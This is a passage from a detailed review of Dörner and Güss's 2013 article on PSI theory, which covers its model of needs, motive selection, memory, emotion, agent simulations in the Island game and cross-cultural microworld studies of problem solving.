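# Dörner and Güss's 2013 article on PSI, a computer model of thinking, motivation and emotion

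## The article and the theory it presents

"PSI: A Computational Architecture of Cognition, Motivation, and Emotion", by the psychologists Dietrich Dörner and C. Dominik Güss, appeared in September 2013 in the *Review of General Psychology* (volume 17, issue 3, pages 297–317). Dörner works at the University of Bamberg in Germany and Güss at the University of North Florida. The article describes PSI theory, Dörner's account of how needs, emotions and thinking together control what a person does. The name comes from the Greek letter Ψ, a common abbreviation for psychology, as Dörner and Güss (2022) explain in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*. Julius Kuhl's "personality systems interactions" theory, one subject of the review *Becoming who you are*, is a different theory with the same abbreviation.

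Dörner's theory grew out of research on complex problem solving (*komplexes Problemlösen*), a term he and his colleagues introduced in the mid-1970s. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, trace the interest in complex problems to disappointment with the "general problem solver", an early computer program that could handle only problems with a clear goal and a clear set of permitted moves. Real problems seldom have either. Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017), in *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, define a complex problem as one that has many interacting variables, keeps changing even if nobody acts, and is partly hidden from the person who has to deal with it.

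Running a town is a problem of this kind, but researchers cannot give participants a real town to run, so they use microworlds. These are computer simulations of a town, a company or a forest fire in which a participant takes on a role, gathers information and makes decisions, and the program calculates the consequences. In the microworld Lohhausen, participants served as mayor of a small town simulated with more than 2,000 variables, and ten simulated years passed in ten hours. Dörner and Funke report that the ability to stay calm and the ability to switch easily between analysing details and taking in the whole predicted who governed well, while scores on conventional intelligence tests did not. Under the pressure of complex systems, people also tend towards what Dörner named an "emergency reaction" of the intellect: they reflect less on their own conduct, act quickly and take greater risks,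 and form sweeping hypotheses that they hardly test.

If composure predicts success and intelligence does not, a theory that covers only thinking leaves out something that matters. Dörner built PSI theory to cover motivation and emotion as well. He set it out mainly in German, in *Bauplan für eine Seele* ("Blueprint for a soul", 1999) and, with co-authors, in *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens* (2002). Bach (2005) cites these two books for his one-page English sketch, *Studying Emotion and Interaction between Autonomous Cognitive Agents*. Bach, Bauer and Vuine (2007), who had built their own software on the theory, summarised it in *MicroPsi* because so little of it had appeared in English. The 2013 article gave English readers a twenty-page account co-written by Dörner himself.

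The word "architecture" in the article's title is a technical term. According to Dörner, Levi and colleagues in *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, an undated paper in German, Allen Newell brought it into psychology from his work on computers. A cognitive architecture is a general model of the mind's fixed structure, specified in enough detail to run as a program on many different tasks. Dörner and his colleagues compare it to the building plan of a house, which is complete but abstract until somebody builds from it. The classical examples, ACT-R and Soar, deal mainly with thinking.

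In the abstract, Dörner and Güss call PSI theory a "formalized computational architecture of human psychological processes". They say it differs from existing theories because it models motivation and emotion as well as cognition, and how the three affect one another. They name five basic human needs and describe how perception, schemas in memory, planning and action serve to satisfy them. They define emotions, which PSI theory treats as changes in the manner of thinking, and trace their role through a specific example. They also point to a neural basis and offer "some evidence" for the theory's validity. This account relies on the abstract for the article's claims and on freely available papers by Dörner, Güss and their co-workers for how the theory works.

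### Needs as tanks

Güss and colleagues list the five needs. The first groups together the existential needs, which are thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain. The second is sexuality. The third is affiliation, the need to belong to a group. The fourth is certainty, the need to be able to predict what will happen, and the fifth is competence, the need to cope with problems and bring about effects. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, a paper on the sunk-cost effect, also includes power, control and autonomy under competence and connects it with status and self-worth.

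All of these needs work in the same way. Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The life of Ψ"), an undated German paper, explain it through a simulated creature, a steam engine on wheels that roams an island in search of water for its boiler and oil for its burner. They chose a steam engine to show how general the principles are. One can picture a row of tanks inside the machine, each with a mark on its wall showing the required level. A need is the signal that the liquid in a tank is below its mark. Calling the machine thirsty means only that it has this signal for water. Using water lowers the level and drinking raises it.

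The tanks for certainty, competence and affiliation hold nothing material, but signals fill and drain them in the same way. Certainty falls a little whenever an expectation fails and rises a little whenever one comes true, even if the event is unpleasant. Someone who expects a storm and then gets soaked gains certainty. Ignorance also drains the tank. A thirsty agent loses certainty if it cannot recall any place with water, or if it knows of one but not how to get there. Low certainty pushes the agent to explore. For affiliation, Dörner and Güss (2022) list smiles, body contact and approval as signals that fill the tank, and an angry face or disapproval as signals that empty it. People also learn such signals from their group, so a punk feels better at the sight of somebody else's Mohawk.

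Competence differs from the other needs because it is affected by all of them. When the agent drinks, both its water tank and its competence tank fill, since satisfying any need counts as a success. Competence drains for as long as any need stays unmet, whichever need it is, because the need's persistence indicates that the agent's abilities do not suffice to remove it. Prolonged thirst therefore also lowers the agent's confidence. In 2022, Dörner and Güss applied the same reasoning to failed predictions and rejection by others, which they class as failures that also drain competence.

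One consequence is that people can raise their competence through successes unrelated to the problem they face. Wrecking a telephone box has an effect, and so does shouting at somebody who then falls silent. In the version of the agent that Dörner, Levi and colleagues describe, satisfying a need also adds more to competence the larger the need was beforehand. An agent that has learned its way to food and water never gets very hungry or thirsty, so each satisfaction adds little to its competence, which also falls slowly by itself. In simulation runs that Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe, set in a simplified world instead of the island, this eventually led the agent to leave its usual paths and enter unfamiliar parts of the maze. Its designers had not programmed a separate need for variety, and this behaviour, which resembles boredom, resulted from the way competence rises and falls.

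The theory allows for differences between people, which Güss and colleagues attribute to different set points (where the mark on the tank lies) and to how quickly a deviation begins.

### How one need takes charge

A need gives the agent direction only when it is linked to a goal, a situation in which the agent could satisfy the need. The need then becomes a motive. The agent learns these links from experience. Dörner, Schaub and Detje give the example of the sausage stand on the market square in Coburg. Someone who has satisfied their hunger there will think of the stand when they are hungry again. Places where the agent came to harm become negative goals, which it then avoids.

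Several motives are usually active at once, and only one of them can guide action. The selection follows what psychologists call the expectancy–value principle. In the simplest case the program multiplies two quantities:

motive strength = strength of the need × expected success

The motive with the highest product takes over. Here is a small example, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1.

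| Need | Strength of need | Expected success | Motive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Hunger | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Certainty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Thirst is by far the strongest need, yet the agent looks for food because it knows where to find hazelnuts and has only a vague memory of water. If a pond then comes into view, the expected success for thirst jumps to 0.9 and its product to 0.72, which is now higher than the product for hunger. How readily the agent switches to drinking depends on another setting, the selection threshold, which protects the current motive against competing ones. With a high threshold, the agent may keep looking for hazelnuts and roll past the pond.

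The rule makes sense because meeting a strong need is worth more than meeting a weak one, and pursuing an unreachable goal wastes effort. It also distinguishes PSI theory from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people must satisfy their needs for food and safety before esteem can motivate them. Güss and colleagues make this comparison and point out that no need has a fixed rank in PSI theory. For example, a person who is about to solve a problem can forget to eat lunch.

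Because the formula multiplies a need's urgency by its chance of success, a need with almost no chance of success can hardly ever be selected, however urgent it becomes. Under this formula alone, an agent that is almost out of water and has no idea where to find any would keep gathering nuts. The theory contains a partial remedy. Not knowing where to find water lowers the agent's certainty, and low certainty leads it to explore, so it may find water. Whether it does so in time depends on the settings. Dörner, Schaub and Detje also mention the option of giving the existential needs extra weight, which would restore a little of Maslow's ranking.

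### Memory, quads and planning

To act on a motive, the agent needs to know what the world looks like and what its own actions do. Dörner, Schaub and Detje build all of this knowledge from a single element, a "theoretical neuron", and a single format for joining these neurons into schemas, which are stored patterns of an object, a situation or a course of action. The 2013 abstract uses the corresponding term "quad structure". A quad is the basic unit of memory, a small assembly of neuron-like elements with four kinds of link. *Por* leads to what follows, *ret* to what comes before, *sub* down to a thing's parts, and *sur* up to the whole it belongs to.

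The schema for a face, for example, has *sub* links to schemas for the eye region and the nose, and the nose in turn consists of short line segments. *Por* links join the segments in sequence, and each carries a distance, such as "three units up". In PSI theory, perception is a series of guesses and checks. When the program detects a vertical line, it follows the *sur* links to find schemas that contain such a line, picks a possible match, such as a left eye, and checks whether the other lines are where that schema places them.

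Actions have the same structure. The basic unit is a triplet of a situation, an action and an expected result. For example, when there is a teacup, the hand moves towards it, and the expected result is that the fingers feel the handle. If they do, the next triplet lifts the cup; otherwise, a link leads back and the hand keeps moving.

The agent acquires such pieces by keeping a running record of what it perceives and does, most of which fades quickly. When a need arises or the agent satisfies one, however, the program strengthens the entries just before that event, and these become lasting schemas. Each link has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. Strengthening changes *s* to (√*s* + *V*)², and each unit of time without use changes it to √(*s*² − *Z*), where *V* and *Z* are constants. With *Z* at 0.02, the value in the paper's example, a link of strength 0.9 falls only to 0.889 in one step, but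 a link of 0.2 falls to 0.141. By the same formula, the weak link is gone after two steps, while the strong one lasts about forty. The theory therefore needs no separate stores for short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the newest stretch of the record, which has not yet had time to fade. Schemas that have lost some of their details fit more situations, so forgetting also produces abstract concepts, though it causes some confusion between things that merely look alike.

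When the agent has a motive, it tries three methods in order. It first searches memory for a complete path from the present situation to a goal. If it finds none, it plans by assembling a new path from fragments of old ones. If planning also fails, it uses trial and error, preferring actions it has not yet tried in that place.

Planning is a search through the network. Activation spreads from the present situation, and the program lists all the actions it reaches. A second wave spreads from the goal and produces a second list. Activation then spreads from both lists at once, and where the two waves meet there is an action that leads from the present situation to the goal. If no single action reaches the goal, the program picks one that applies, works out its result and repeats the procedure from there. At a dead end, it returns to an earlier link in the chain and tries a different action.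 Long unsuccessful planning lowers competence, and at some point the agent gives up.

Dörner, Schaub and Detje print the record of one such search from a simplified world in which each situation is a six-digit code. The thirsty agent stood at 111 010 and had to reach 101 000. It considered the sequence of actions E, F, G, F, but rejected it because it would end at 111 000, where the agent had been hurt before. The sequence E, F, M would lead to 101 110, which the program rated as fairly similar to the goal, although it differed from the goal by two digits, as many as the starting point did. The agent carried out those three actions, then G and F, and reached the goal.

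### What runs as a program and what remains a proposal

Dörner, Schaub and Detje call the theory exact and formalised, and say its great advantage is that one can turn it into a program and watch it run. Dörner, Levi and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that it largely exists as a program. The parts that run include need levels, motive selection, learning, forgetting and planning. The agent in *Das Leben von Ψ* used them on an island of 45 places, where it could move in eight directions and perform a few manipulations, such as shaking and hammering.

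That agent lived alone, so it had no need for affiliation, and its makers do not mention sexuality among its needs. It therefore had three of the five human needs in the 2013 article. The agent could "speak", but its makers had written the sentences in advance and tied each to an internal state. It also could not examine and change its own way of thinking. Its makers regard that ability as the core of human thought, so they hesitate to call the agent's planning "thinking" in the full sense.

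Outsiders have doubted that the theory is precise enough to count as a formal model. Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, considers it too imprecise for anyone to derive algorithms from it. This is an overstatement, since Dörner's group had agents running. Bach and colleagues make a narrower and more convincing criticism. They describe the theory as largely qualitative. In their view, Dörner's own programs leave unspecified most of the algorithms and parameter values that a working program needs, and do not separate the theory from its implementation.

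The whole selection of motives depends on the strength of each need, which the theory defines in more than one way. *Das Leben von Ψ* makes it proportional to the gap in the need's tank. The same paper also has each need accumulate its signals over time and takes the logarithm of the sum, so that a hundred signals of strength 1 count only twice as much as ten. It then mentions a third possibility, a plain sum over time, under which a small, long-standing gap can outweigh a large recent one. These formulas can select different motives from the same set of tanks. A running agent shows that some version of the theory works as a mechanism, but a reader could not rebuild that particular agent from the description.

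The neural claims are less well supported. In the abstract, Dörner and Güss base them on the quad structure, on "specific brain areas" and on the idea of thinking as scanning in a neural network. The program does perform this scanning, in the search described above. Its neurons, however, are theoretical units that pass on activation according to rules the programmers chose, and not everything in the model is built from them. The distances in the face schema are ordinary numbers. Dörner, Schaub and Detje concede that this breaches their own principle, but defend the numbers as shorthand for commands to the eye muscles.

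Dörner, Levi and colleagues themselves give the best reason for caution about quads when they criticize John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, for holding that the if–then rules in his models are psychologically real. They argue that the mind may behave as if it contained such rules, but that this is no evidence that the rules exist in it. Likewise, an agent with a memory made of quads can find water on an island, but this leaves open whether anything in the cortex has that structure.

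## Emotion in the theory, and simulated agents compared with people

In PSI theory an emotion is a state of the whole system. A few settings change, and this changes how the agent perceives, remembers, plans and acts. Dörner did not give the agent a separate module for emotions. Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe these settings at length, then point out that they have been describing emotions without using the word.

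### Arousal, resolution and the other settings

The process starts with certainty and competence. A drop in either makes behaviour such as exploring or fleeing more likely. It also raises arousal, the general readiness to act. Arousal grows with the number and strength of all active needs, so hunger and thirst also contribute to it. It shows in people as tense muscles, a faster heartbeat, deeper breathing and wide pupils, and in the steam engine as higher pressure.

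Arousal also raises the selection threshold, which makes the agent harder to distract from its current motive. This helps it finish a task but can make it overlook a danger. Arousal lowers the resolution level, which is how accurately the program compares patterns.

Perception, recall and planning all consist largely of comparisons, so this setting affects them all. With fewer comparisons the agent reacts faster, but it starts to treat similar things as identical. It may conclude that it has reached a goal when it has only come close, or try an action in a situation that does not allow it. The thirsty agent that was looking for situation 101 000 noticed that 101 110 only resembled it. With a coarse enough comparison, the agent would have accepted 101 110 as the goal and stopped there, still thirsty. Plans also get shorter, because the agent considers fewer branches, and they look more promising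 than they are.

Lower certainty also directly makes the agent interrupt its work more often to check its surroundings, since it should be ready for anything in an unpredictable world. When certainty is very low, this checking takes up nearly all of the agent's time and it gets nothing else done.

Sudden changes have a greater effect than slow ones. Dörner, Schaub and Detje give an example in which certainty stands at 0.9 and an unexpected event worth 0.1 occurs. The program first subtracts twice that amount, so certainty falls to 0.7, and then lets it recover to 0.8. The initial fall sharply increases arousal, and the agent usually stops what it is doing and looks around, which an observer would describe as fright.

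The emotion an observer sees depends on how the levels combine. If certainty is low but competence is high, the agent explores boldly. Dörner, Levi and colleagues compare this agent to the boy in the Grimms' tale who set out to learn what fear was. If both are low, the agent retreats to places it knows, which looks like anxiety. In a milder form of flight, it stops looking at whatever has turned out to be unpredictable.

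### Anger, step by step

In *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004), Dörner and Starker attribute anger to a sudden fall in competence. Arousal jumps and resolution falls. The agent recalls only some of the actions it could take, plans roughly, and acts fast and at high risk.

Dörner, Schaub and Detje work through a similar case, in which somebody puts an obstacle in the agent's way as it heads for water. The obstacle is unexpected, so certainty drops and arousal rises. Clearing it proves difficult, so competence drops too and arousal rises further. If the agent still has a moderate amount of competence, it attacks the obstacle, partly to find something that has an effect, which would restore competence, and partly to learn what the obstacle does. Because resolution is low, the attack is rather blind and may not work. An agent with little competence left is more likely to flee or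 watch from a distance. An agent with a lot of competence never gets very aroused and examines the obstacle calmly.

In the paper, low competence makes the agent hesitate and plan for longer because it has no confidence in its abilities, whereas in anger a loss of competence makes planning shorter. These effects can be reconciled, since anger follows a sudden drop in competence and hesitation goes with a low level. But both can act on the same agent, and the verbal theory does not specify which will be stronger. If we know only that somebody has failed at something, the theory fits a rash response as well as a timid one. To predict which will occur, we need to know the person's level of competence and their settings beforehand.

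### What the account leaves out

This account covers what an emotion does. It does not address what it is like to be angry, and nothing in the settings implies that the agent feels anything. When Dörner, Schaub and Detje's agent cannot find water, it prints a ready-made sentence saying that the task is too hard for it. They insist that this is not a trick to make the program seem human and that the agent does feel helpless, because the program's running measure of its competence has fallen. But they define helplessness as a low reading on that measure, so their argument restates the definition and leaves open whether the machine experiences anything.

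Dörner and Güss concede that the agent is incapable of love, jealousy, pride and grief, because these require the ability to reflect on oneself. To grieve, it would have to understand that something that used to satisfy many of its needs will never do so again. They believe they know how to add self-reflection. But self-reflection is one more function, so adding it would still leave open whether the agent experiences emotion.

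Dörner, Levi and colleagues have fewer reservations about jealousy. They imagine a lonely green robot that depends on a red one for signs of approval. If a blue robot draws the red one's attention away, the green robot might work out the cause and adopt the goal of getting rid of its rival. An observer would certainly call this jealousy, though the green robot would need only some skill at analysing situations.

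### Why build an agent at all

The case for the method holds whether or not machines have feelings. Hardly anyone thinks about a problem for long without getting annoyed at the lack of a solution or feeling proud of an idea. Someone who realizes they cannot solve it may keep working only to avoid looking foolish, so their motive has changed too. Dörner, Schaub and Detje conclude that psychologists who study thinking, feeling and wanting separately will miss how each affects the others.

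Dörner and Güss propose to explain these processes by constructing them, an approach they call "synthetic psychology". Writing a theory as a program exposes missing steps that could go unnoticed in words, because the program stops or does something absurd. They report that their own first versions behaved pitifully, and that it helped to give the agent a face with muscles that respond to its internal state, because people see at once when an expression does not fit. Dörner, Levi and colleagues add that a simulation tests whether hypotheses are consistent with one another and shows what follows from all of them together. It also permits experiments that would be impossible on people, such as holding an agent's arousal at one level for its entire life while changing nothing else.

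Dörner, Schaub and Detje rank three tests of the theory. The weakest is whether the agent's behaviour seems plausible. A harder test is to adjust the agent until it reproduces what people have already done, but one can always suspect that the theory was changed to fit the data. The best test is to predict human behaviour in detail, and they would like to predict even the behaviour of particular individuals.

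### The Island game

The Bamberg group built a computer game for such tests, "Island", which both people and agents can play. Detje describes the rules in *„Insel“*. The player is on a ship off a volcanic South Sea island and steers a robot called James by remote control to collect nuggets of an invented nuclear fuel. About 150 paths connect the island's 45 places, and the player gets no map. James has an arm that can grasp, suck, sieve, hammer and shake. Some nuggets lie in the open, while others turn up only when the player sieves a dune or hammers a rock.

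Like any steam engine, James needs water and oil. He also needs healing plants to repair damage from rockfalls and sulphur fumes. He breaks down if he runs out of supplies or takes too much damage. Players earned 20 pfennigs per nugget and had to pay five nuggets for each ruined robot.

A person steers the robot James, while the Psi program takes James's place. The conditions are nearly the same for both, though Detje describes them as identical. People come to the game knowing that hazel bushes bear nuts, and they have read what the robot needs, whereas the agent starts with no knowledge of the island.

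Detje reports results for seven groups of people. Two of them, with ten players each, served to test the influence of emotion. The program regularly took nuggets away from one group to annoy them and gave nuggets to the other to please them. The hoped-for differences in behaviour did not appear. The annoyed players collected 40.3 nuggets on average and the pleased players 38.4, and both groups had 6.5 breakdowns. Detje's explanation is that the game was stressful enough by itself. This may be correct, and groups of ten would reveal only large effects anyway. This was the only attempt in these studies to change people's emotions and observe the consequences, and it did not support the theory.

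### Twenty people and twenty agents

Dörner and Starker compared 20 people, who played for two hours, with 20 agents that ran for an equivalent time. Each agent had its own "personality", meaning its own values for parameters such as how steeply arousal rises with a need or how fast competence falls after a failure. An agent whose competence falls fast is soon discouraged, while one whose competence falls slowly and recovers fast keeps trying after it fails.

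The program counted eight things, including successful moves, breakdowns and nuggets. Dörner and Starker plotted the people's average profile against the agents' and found good agreement. They report a canonical correlation of .88, which they call highly significant and similar to earlier results.

A canonical correlation measures how closely two sets of variables go together when each set is weighted to maximize the agreement, so small samples inflate it. With 20 cases and eight measures on each side, even random numbers would usually produce a value above .88. Since Dörner and Starker call theirs highly significant, they probably calculated it in some other way, perhaps from the averages, but they do not explain how in their two-page paper. If they did use the averages, part of the agreement is easy to get, because any robot that moves about a great deal and seldom breaks down will match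 people in having a high average for movement and a low one for breakdowns.

Results for an earlier version of the agent, from the summer of 2000, show how uneven the agreement with people can be. They come from Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing a need for affiliation in PSI") and are compared here with the averages of the ten people in the control group of Detje's other paper.

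| Average per game | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 110.6 | 113.6 |
| Failed moves | 135.5 | 128.1 |
| Different places visited | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Breakdowns | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Successful manipulations of objects | 172.3 | 97.3 |
| Failed manipulations of objects | 43.7 | 198.4 |
| Nuggets collected | 44.9 | 25.7 |

The agents came very close to people in moving around and staying alive, but they handled objects much less successfully. People succeeded with objects about four times as often as they failed, while the agents failed twice as often as they succeeded.

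Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If half the players roam the island and half stay close to the water, a group of agents that all do something in between can match the average without resembling any player. This may have happened here, because Detje found very large differences between players and several distinct styles of play. Detje also mentions that Dörner had managed to reproduce quite different individuals by changing the agent's settings. That is an achievement, but it belongs to the second kind of test, in which the agent is adjusted after the event. To predict an individual, the researchers would have to fix the settings first, for instance from the person's behaviour in another task, and then let the agent play.

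### Holding arousal and resolution still

Dörner and Starker then reran the same 20 agents with arousal and resolution fixed at a medium level. The table gives their *t*-values, which express the difference between two groups relative to the variation within them. A positive value means the "emotional" agents, whose settings changed, scored higher.

| Measure | *t* | Emotional agents had |
|---|---|---|
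| Successful moves | 2.92 | more |
| Failed moves | 1.34 | no significant difference |
| Different places visited | −3.05 | fewer |
| Breakdowns | −7.96 | fewer |
| Approaches to objects | 1.76 | no significant difference |
| Successful manipulations | 20.33 | more |
| Failed manipulations | −2.71 | fewer |
| Nuggets collected | 14.62 | more |

These effects are large. With 20 agents in each group, the groups differed by about four and a half standard deviations in nuggets and two and a half in breakdowns. The emotional agents achieved this while seeing less of the island. Katrin Hille made the same comparison in 1997 with a forerunner of the program, and according to Dörner and Starker, the emotional systems generally did better there too.

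Dörner and Güss attribute the emotional agents' advantage to flexibility, since these agents adjust their behaviour to how uncertain the situation is and how competent they are to deal with it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that, in this game, variable arousal and resolution work much better than one particular constant setting. That medium setting may simply be a bad choice, and another fixed level might do better. A fairer test would try many fixed levels and compare the best of them with the emotional agents. It would also include a controller that adjusts its accuracy by some rule unrelated to needs, such as the time left before the water runs out. If the emotional agents beat that as well, the case for emotion would be much stronger.

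The label "without emotions" is also too strong under PSI theory itself, because Dörner and Starker report fixing only two settings. In the theory, the tendencies to flee, to explore and to seek out successes are also part of emotion, and nothing in the paper indicates that the agents with fixed settings lacked them.

### A need for company, and teddy bears

Detje's experiments changed the agent's needs instead of its settings, by adding a need for affiliation that grew slowly. There were still no other agents on the island, so the agent had to satisfy this need by kissing a teddy bear. Detje ran 20 agents under each condition.

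| Average per run | No such need | Need, no way to satisfy it | Need, one teddy | Need, eight teddies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 113.6 | 127.9 | 138.4 | 125.2 |
| Approaches to objects | 187.0 | 154.8 | 218.5 | 238.8 |
| Breakdowns | 6.75 | 6.85 | 6.40 | 6.00 |
| Nuggets collected | 25.7 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 26.8 |

Agents that could not satisfy the need wandered more and took less interest in the objects around them. Those with a single teddy bear, placed at the starting point, also visited more distinct places than the control group (38.4 against 35.4). Agents with eight bears travelled less than those with one and examined objects the most. Another group knew how to kiss but had no bears, and these agents mainly made additional failed attempts.

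The agents with eight bears also had significantly fewer breakdowns than the control group, even though they had one more need to meet. This result is unreliable, because when Detje reran the control group with only the random numbers changed, the two control groups also differed significantly in breakdowns. The changes in wandering and in approaches to objects are larger and form a consistent pattern, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

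One group of agents kept pursuing a need for company that they had no hope of satisfying, which does not fit the simple rule for choosing a motive. That rule multiplies a need's strength by its expected success, so agents should hardly ever pursue a hopeless need. These agents switched motives without having satisfied a need only 4.3 times per run, compared with 12.8 times in the control group. Detje attributes this to the need inevitably growing to its maximum strength. The program must therefore have assigned the need some chance of success, or have used a different rule.

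Detje concludes that the program is an adequate implementation of the theory. He argues that this is less trivial than it sounds, because programs with so many interacting parts often behave unexpectedly. The results show that the agent can take on an extra need and behave sensibly. They provide little evidence about sociability, since a teddy bear satisfies the added need in the same way that a pond satisfies the need for water.

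Detje reports that the agents kept repeating actions that had already failed and planned very badly. In the control group, agents made about four plans per run, and only one plan succeeded across all 20 runs. Detje recommends that the program also plan backwards from the goal. If the emotional agents of 2004 planned no better than these predecessors, their advantage can hardly have come from better plans, although planning is one of the main things the resolution level is supposed to affect. Recording the settings during a run would help to find the source of the advantage. Detje expected agents with an unsatisfied need for company to be more aroused than the others, but could not check because the program did not log arousal.

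## Studies of people: culture and error in simulated problems

Dörner and Güss have also studied people without comparing them to agents. In some of these studies, they used the same microworlds in several countries to see whether people who grew up under different conditions deal differently with an unfamiliar problem. In another, they collected the mistakes people make and tried to explain them in terms of needs.

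### A cold store that responds late

Güss and Dörner (2011), in *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, used a microworld called Coldstore in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States. The player has to keep a supermarket's cold store at 4 °C by turning a control wheel, because the thermostat has broken down.

The task is difficult because the temperature responds to the wheel only after a delay. If the store is too warm, a player may turn the wheel towards cold, see no change, and turn it further. The corrections then take effect together, and the temperature drops far below 4 degrees. The player turns the wheel hard the other way, and the temperature rises far above 4 degrees. Güss and Robinson (2014), in *Predicted causality in decision making*, call people who do this "oscillators". "Adaptors" watch the temperature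 over long stretches and adjust it slowly.

Güss and Dörner made three predictions. The first was that only about 20% of the participants would cope adequately, as in the original German study of 1986. The second was that cautious adaptors would do best and extreme oscillators worst. The third was that adaptors would be more common in Germany and the United States, and oscillators in India, the Philippines and Brazil, because cultures differ in their pace of life and their orientation to time. All three held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, computer experience and intelligence. Only the third is about culture. If four people in five fail to cope, the countries differ in how often people make a mistake that is very common everywhere.

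### Values, strategies and results

Güss and Tuason (2009), in *Fire and Ice*, looked for an explanation in people's values. Their 535 students, from the same five countries, played both Coldstore and WinFire. In WinFire, the player sends trucks and helicopters to protect three small towns and the surrounding forest from fires. Fast action helps in WinFire but hurts in Coldstore, so a general preference for action would not help in both.

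| Average per student | Germany | United States | Brazil | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstore: wheel adjustments | 63.7 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| Coldstore: total deviation from target | 396 | 507 | 667 | 675 | 728 |
| WinFire: units moved | 107.1 | 116.8 | 84.1 | 106.4 | 61.8 |
| WinFire: forest saved | 56.6% | 55.6% | 48.6% | 51.2% | 49.0% |

The Indian students were the least active group in the fire game and the most active in the cold store, so no culture can be called more inclined to act in general. The German and US students acted more in the fire game, where that helped, and less in the cold store, where it did harm. The differences in the fire game are also small in practical terms. If the player gives no orders, 45.2% of the forest survives, and the average student saved 52.3%.

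Güss and Tuason expected values to influence strategy, and strategy to influence performance. The link between strategy and performance was well supported, especially in the cold store, where the number of wheel adjustments, computer experience and intelligence together accounted for about 40% of the variation in performance. Values were only weakly linked to strategy. Together with computer experience and intelligence, they explained only 12% of the variation in how active students were in either game. Students who valued independence among equals moved more fire engines, as predicted, but those who valued loyalty within a hierarchy turned the wheel more often, not less as predicted.

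The measure of values may be part of the problem, since two questionnaires meant to capture the same four values correlated at only .17 to .36. The model also fitted the German data poorly in both games, although the journal version, *Fire and ice* (2011), reports that the model held in every national sample.

### Thinking aloud

In many of these sessions the students also had to say their thoughts aloud. *Oh no, the forest is burning!* (2022) analyzes recordings of this from four of the countries, 256 from WinFire and 247 from Coldstore. Coders sorted every statement into categories, and a program then calculated which kind of statement tended to follow which. The aim was to find out what people do just after noticing a problem. The hypotheses were that Brazilians would express emotions and talk about themselves, Germans would plan, Filipinos would gather information and Americans would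 state solutions.

In the cold store, 41% of the statements that followed a problem in the German recordings concerned planning, decisions or action, compared with 26% in the US recordings and 19% in the Brazilian ones. These results fit the German prediction well and the American one fairly well. Filipinos most often continued describing the problem (29%), and only 13% of their next statements were about gathering information. The results fit the Brazilian prediction poorly. Negative remarks about oneself or one's feelings made up 15% of the Brazilians' next statements in the cold store and 23% in the fire game, slightly less than among the Americans (16% and 25%).

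The countries differed significantly in the cold store but not in the fire game. The study's explanation is that burning trees are easy to see, while a thermostat that seems not to react leaves room for culturally learned habits. This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weak. The test statistic reported for the fire game, 6.27, can be reproduced almost exactly by entering the published percentages as though they were counts, which amounts to 60 or 70 statements per country, whatever the real number was. A test on so few statements would detect only large differences. The study also did not test whether the countries differed *more* in one game than in the other, which its conclusion requires.

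The analysis also left out recordings with few changes between kinds of statement, including the entire Indian sample, so it describes only people who talk readily while they work. It cites Güss and Dörner's cold-store study as evidence that Filipinos were the most cautious group, but that study found that they tended to oscillate.

Much of the cross-cultural evidence probably comes from a single round of data collection, so these studies are not several independent confirmations. The think-aloud study and *Fire and Ice* shared a research grant and used the same two games, and the 535 students appear again, with the same breakdown by country, in Dörner and Güss's work on errors.

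### Where PSI theory comes in

Needs have hardly featured in these studies so far. Güss and Tuason measured values, and the 2022 study mentions PSI theory only in its discussion, which suggests that complex problems threaten people's feeling of competence. *The use of microworlds in the study of dynamic decision making across cultures* (Guss and Evans, 2012) reviews three such studies and attributes the differences between cultures to learning, values and culturally specific strategies.

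Güss and Robinson cite the 2013 article for the idea that people choose between options by importance, urgency and likelihood of success. They propose that the basic needs may be the same everywhere, but culture could affect how much each need matters and how much success people expect. PSI theory's rule for choosing a motive multiplies the strength of a need by expected success, so culture could change either factor.

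Dörner and Güss take their evidence from studies designed for other purposes. In one, participants from four Asian countries reported that their needs for competence and autonomy were less satisfied than participants from the Americas did. Low satisfaction doesn't show how important a need is, because in the tank picture a need can go unsatisfied either because the mark is high or because little flows in. In another study, Brazilians made shorter plans with fewer alternatives than Germans did, at a time of extreme inflation in Brazil. It makes sense not to plan far ahead when prices are unpredictable. But the Brazilians were also more optimistic about their decisions. A simple reading of PSI theory would suggest the opposite, since failed predictions reduce certainty and competence, which should lower expected success.

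To test the proposal, researchers would have to measure needs in several cultures while people work on a problem, or give Psi agents different settings for different cultures and compare them with people. A search found no studies that did either. The closest, *Stable versus flexible dynamic decision making across cultures* (Güss, Fadil and colleagues, 2012), measured intolerance of ambiguity, which resembles a strong need for certainty, in German and US participants who ran a simulated chocolate company. Intolerance of ambiguity did not predict how much or how flexibly participants decided. This counts only mildly against the theory, because a general dislike of unclear situations is different from a need that rises and falls during a game.

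Software designers have also combined PSI theory with ideas about culture, but to design computer characters rather than to explain why students in Manila and Bamberg turn a wheel differently. In *Culture-personality based affective model*, Nazir, Enz and colleagues (2009) proposed a character that combines PSI theory with Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions and the "Big Five" personality traits. Aylett and Paiva, in *Computational Modelling of Culture and Affect*, describe FAtiMA-PSI, an architecture for animated characters in a program about cultural sensitivity.

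PSI theory could explain oscillation, at least in outline. When turning the wheel seems to do nothing, the player's sense of certainty and competence falls and arousal rises. The player then thinks more coarsely and stays fixed on the current reading. But wild swings in temperature also lower the sense of competence, and without measurements during the game, nobody can tell whether that drop or the oscillation comes first.

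### Twenty-four errors

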